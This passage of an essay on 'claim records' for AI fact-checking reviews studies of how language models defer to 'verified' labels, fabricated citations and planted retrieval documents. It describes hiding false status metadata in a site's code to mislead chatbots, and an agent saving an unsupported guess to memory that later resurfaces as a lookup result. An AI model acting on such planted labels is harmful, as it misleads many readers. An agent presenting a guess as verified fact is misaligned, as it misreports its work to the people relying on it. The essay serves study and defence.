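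Models that judge claims without a database have a different weakness. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. The smallest Llama model declined only 10% and was 63% accurate. All five made more mistakes on claims stated as facts than on claims stated as opinions, even though statements like the 18% are the ones readers most need checked. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

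### Labelling a record "unchecked"

A claim record would contain warnings as well as verdicts. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether a model acts on such warnings. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. In some conversations it received a record containing a code that could be right or wrong. One version of the record had extra fields marking it "unchecked" and warning that "retrieval is not verification". In a separate run, the model could look the item up with a checking tool.

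| | Followed a wrong record | Answered correctly from a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain record | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Record marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |
| Checking tool available | 0 of 96 | 48 of 48 |

With the warnings, the model still followed wrong records, and it used fewer of the right ones. These are small numbers from one artificial task, and Bronder changed ten fields and their order at once, so the effect can't be traced to any single change. Following a wrong record may also have been reasonable, since the model had no evidence against it. When the model had the tool, it checked the item in all 144 conversations and was right every time. This suggests that a link to something a model can check may be more useful than a warning, though lookups are rarely as quick or reliable as they were here.

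Other experiments attach scores to sources, with little benefit so far. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which the model gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranked documents from reliable sources higher, but for some queries this gave worse results than ordinary ranking. The paper concludes that a source's general reputation needs to be combined with a check of the particular content.

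The design of *ReliableRAG* (2026) shows that such methods take accurate credibility scores for granted. For each question, the researchers planted three documents that supported the same wrong answer. In what they call the ideal setting, which they treat as an upper limit on performance, every genuine document has a credibility score of 10 and every planted one has a score of 1. In a second setting, a model assigns the scores. Real records would be much closer to the second setting, because whoever planted the documents would also try to get them a score of 10.

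### Retracted papers

Retraction is the clearest test of a status label because it is official. Chatbots have relied on withdrawn papers, and models without web access miss most retractions. The three models in Thelwall's study seldom made the opposite error. Given the full texts of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they called an article retracted only 55 times. When they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong, even when detailed. An answer of "not retracted" from a model without web access is therefore almost worthless, and a convincing explanation of a retraction may be invented.

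A model that receives a retraction notice must also revise the conclusions it drew from the retracted paper. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) gave ten models statements that supported an answer and later withdrew some of them. Accuracy varied widely by model. On one set of problems, Qwen3 32B was right at least 91% of the time in every condition, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B ranged from 18% to 62%. A retraction notice in the prompt may therefore help some chatbots but do little for others.

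### Labels that look official

Models can also give a label too much weight. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated them with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Although no such source existed, seven of the models each changed between 45% and 88% of the answers they had first got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, seemed unaffected. The group also included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and newer versions of all three have since come out.

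In all five models for which the researchers varied the wording, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source changed the most. Most of the eight models deferred less to a user who claimed to be an expert than to a "verified" source, even when both gave the same wrong answer. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore not stop it from deferring to a "verified" source that is wrong.

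The team also tried to remove the tendency from inside the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. By comparing these lists for prompts with and without an endorsement, the researchers found the average difference between them, a "direction" v. They then took any list h and subtracted the part that lay along that direction:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α set to 1, this removes that part entirely. On trivia, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3.5 accepted from a "verified source" fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. OLMo-3.1 improved less, from 83.4% to 64.0%, and Gemma 4 hardly improved. The researchers did not test whether the altered models still made good use of correct sources. This is essential for claim records, because a model that ignores every official-looking label will also ignore a genuine retraction notice.

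Citations have a similar effect. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on claims with and without citations, using 220,564 prompts. Adding a citation, real or fabricated, made the models hallucinate more often. The effect was strongest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, which raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. So an entry in a record's "source" field might influence a model even if the source doesn't exist.

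AI agents also favour some sources over others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 agents that chose products, hotels or papers to cite. When the worse of two items came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the agents picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. Relabelling an item with a favoured source made agents more likely to pick it, which gives people a reason to falsify the source field. Filling in missing information about the items weakened the preference, which is an argument for complete records.

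Giving a model more text doesn't necessarily help it judge sources. *AuthorityBench* (2026) asked models how authoritative websites were and compared the answers with PageRank, which is based on how many important pages link to a site. The models generally did worse when they could see the page's text, perhaps because they treated fluent writing as a sign of authority. PageRank measures a site's standing, not its accuracy, so this result shows only that the models misjudged reputation.

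*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that the stated source of an argument biases humans' judgements of its logic more than language models' judgements. But a widely used chatbot that relies on a fake label can pass the mistake to millions of people, far more than one person making the same mistake would usually mislead.

Anyone can exploit these weaknesses by writing metadata that machines read but human visitors don't see. The taxi drivers' association could hide "status: refuted by verified source" in its website's code, much as Williams-Cook hid the duck company's address. Signatures offer some protection, but only if software checks them before the text reaches the model. A model that only reads the word "signed" in its prompt can't check whether it is true, just as the models that read "verified" couldn't.

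### How faithfully answers carry their sources

An AI summary can lose information even when the underlying record is sound. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the pages the overview cited.

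| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| They support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%. In one contradicted claim, an overview said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its own source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

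The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers could not read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the pages. The automatic checker seems reliable, since its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

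A dispute status would help most with the 1.4% where sources conflict. One overview gave only 2024 as the year of a film, although one cited source gave 2023 and another gave 2024. If the dispute had been recorded, the overview could have given both years, but a model that misses a disagreement between two pages might also miss a field describing it.

Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the overviews was largely independent of the quality of their sources, so a rating of the source can't replace a check that the answer matches it. The sites the overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results, although the top three links scored slightly higher than the cited sites.

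An overview that faithfully repeated the 18% would fall into the first row of the table despite the sensor fault, and fewer readers would open the article to look for a correction. In an experiment that Xu's team cites, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. If the newspaper prints a correction at the top of its article, readers who don't open the article will see it only if the summary includes it.

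### AI checks that count as independent evidence

AI programs already write most of the notes that X displays, and other AI systems can read them. Bronder describes how an unsupported guess can gain authority when it is saved and later retrieved. In the example, an agent infers from a half-finished conversation that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves that conclusion. Four days later, another session queries the memory store about the customer and gets the guess back with a record number and a timestamp. The guess now looks like the result of a lookup, though nobody has learned anything new about the customer.

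AI systems could similarly make one source for the 18% figure look like several. For example, one chatbot might read the newspaper article and store "confirmed by local press", a second might publish a check based on that entry, and a third might count the article, the entry and the check as three sources.

Having AI systems from different companies check the same claim adds less assurance than one might hope. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models, especially large ones, strongly prefer particular sources, and that these preferences are strongly correlated across models. If five models all favour the same news site, their agreement adds little to what that site reported. A record of an AI-written check should therefore list the evidence the AI system examined, so that other software can detect when checks rely on the same evidence.

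### Whether capable models need stored records

The most serious objection to claim records is that AI may soon make them pointless. When somebody asks about the 18% figure, a capable model could read the council report, find the engineer's correction on the sensor team's page and explain the problem, even if nobody had filled in a form. It would also use current evidence, while a stored verdict might be a year old.

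The duck company shows that this already works in some cases. When Williams-Cook repeated his question later, the chatbot still gave the address but added that the page was a test. Enough people had written about his experiment for the chatbot to find their accounts, even though no record linked the page to its debunking. This approach would also be less work for publishers, who would only have to write clearly in public.

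But the duck page had become famous, whereas the engineer posted her correction on a data page that hardly anyone reads. A chatbot has no special reason to look there unless something links the article to the dataset. A claim record provides that link, and this saves more work than any other part of the record. Bronder's perfect results with a checking tool are not evidence against records either, because the tool gave the model a reliable stored answer to look up.

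One reason to store the results of research is to save money, at least for popular claims. If 20,000 people ask about the bus lanes and a proper check takes 15 pages of reading, separate checks would require 300,000 page reads, while one stored check would require 15, plus 20,000 short lookups. The savings shrink as AI gets cheaper, and they are small for a claim that only three people ever ask about.

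Fresh research can also give different people different answers. Bronder ran one of his tests twice, four days apart, with the same model name and settings. The model followed the wrong record in 14 of 24 cases the first time and 7 of 24 the second. The difference might be chance, or the company might have changed something. Either way, two residents who ask the same question in the same week could form opposite beliefs about the bus lanes. A shared record would give both of them the same evidence, but also the same mistake if the record were wrong.

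Some facts, such as which version of the council report the reporter had open, are known only to the people involved, so research can't uncover them. Many sites also block automated visitors, as Xu's team found with social networks, so a model can research only the pages it is allowed to read.

These records can also help explain what happened when an answer turns out to be wrong. Xu's team had no such records when it checked Google's overviews for climate searches, many of which were about the weather. Only 48% of the claims matched the cited pages, but the pages had changed since, so the overviews may well have been right when Google wrote them. Nobody can now check this from the live pages. A saved copy of each source, or even a hash to test a copy against, would have let an auditor reconstruct what the system had read.

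These arguments support some parts of a record much more than others. A stored verdict is the easiest part for a good model to replace, and the most harmful if a model trusts it too much. Links between claims and their sources, dated versions, signed statements, and objections with their grounds are harder to recreate later, and would make new research faster and easier to check. If the newspaper's record pointed to the dataset and the engineer's notice, a capable model could do the rest of the work itself.
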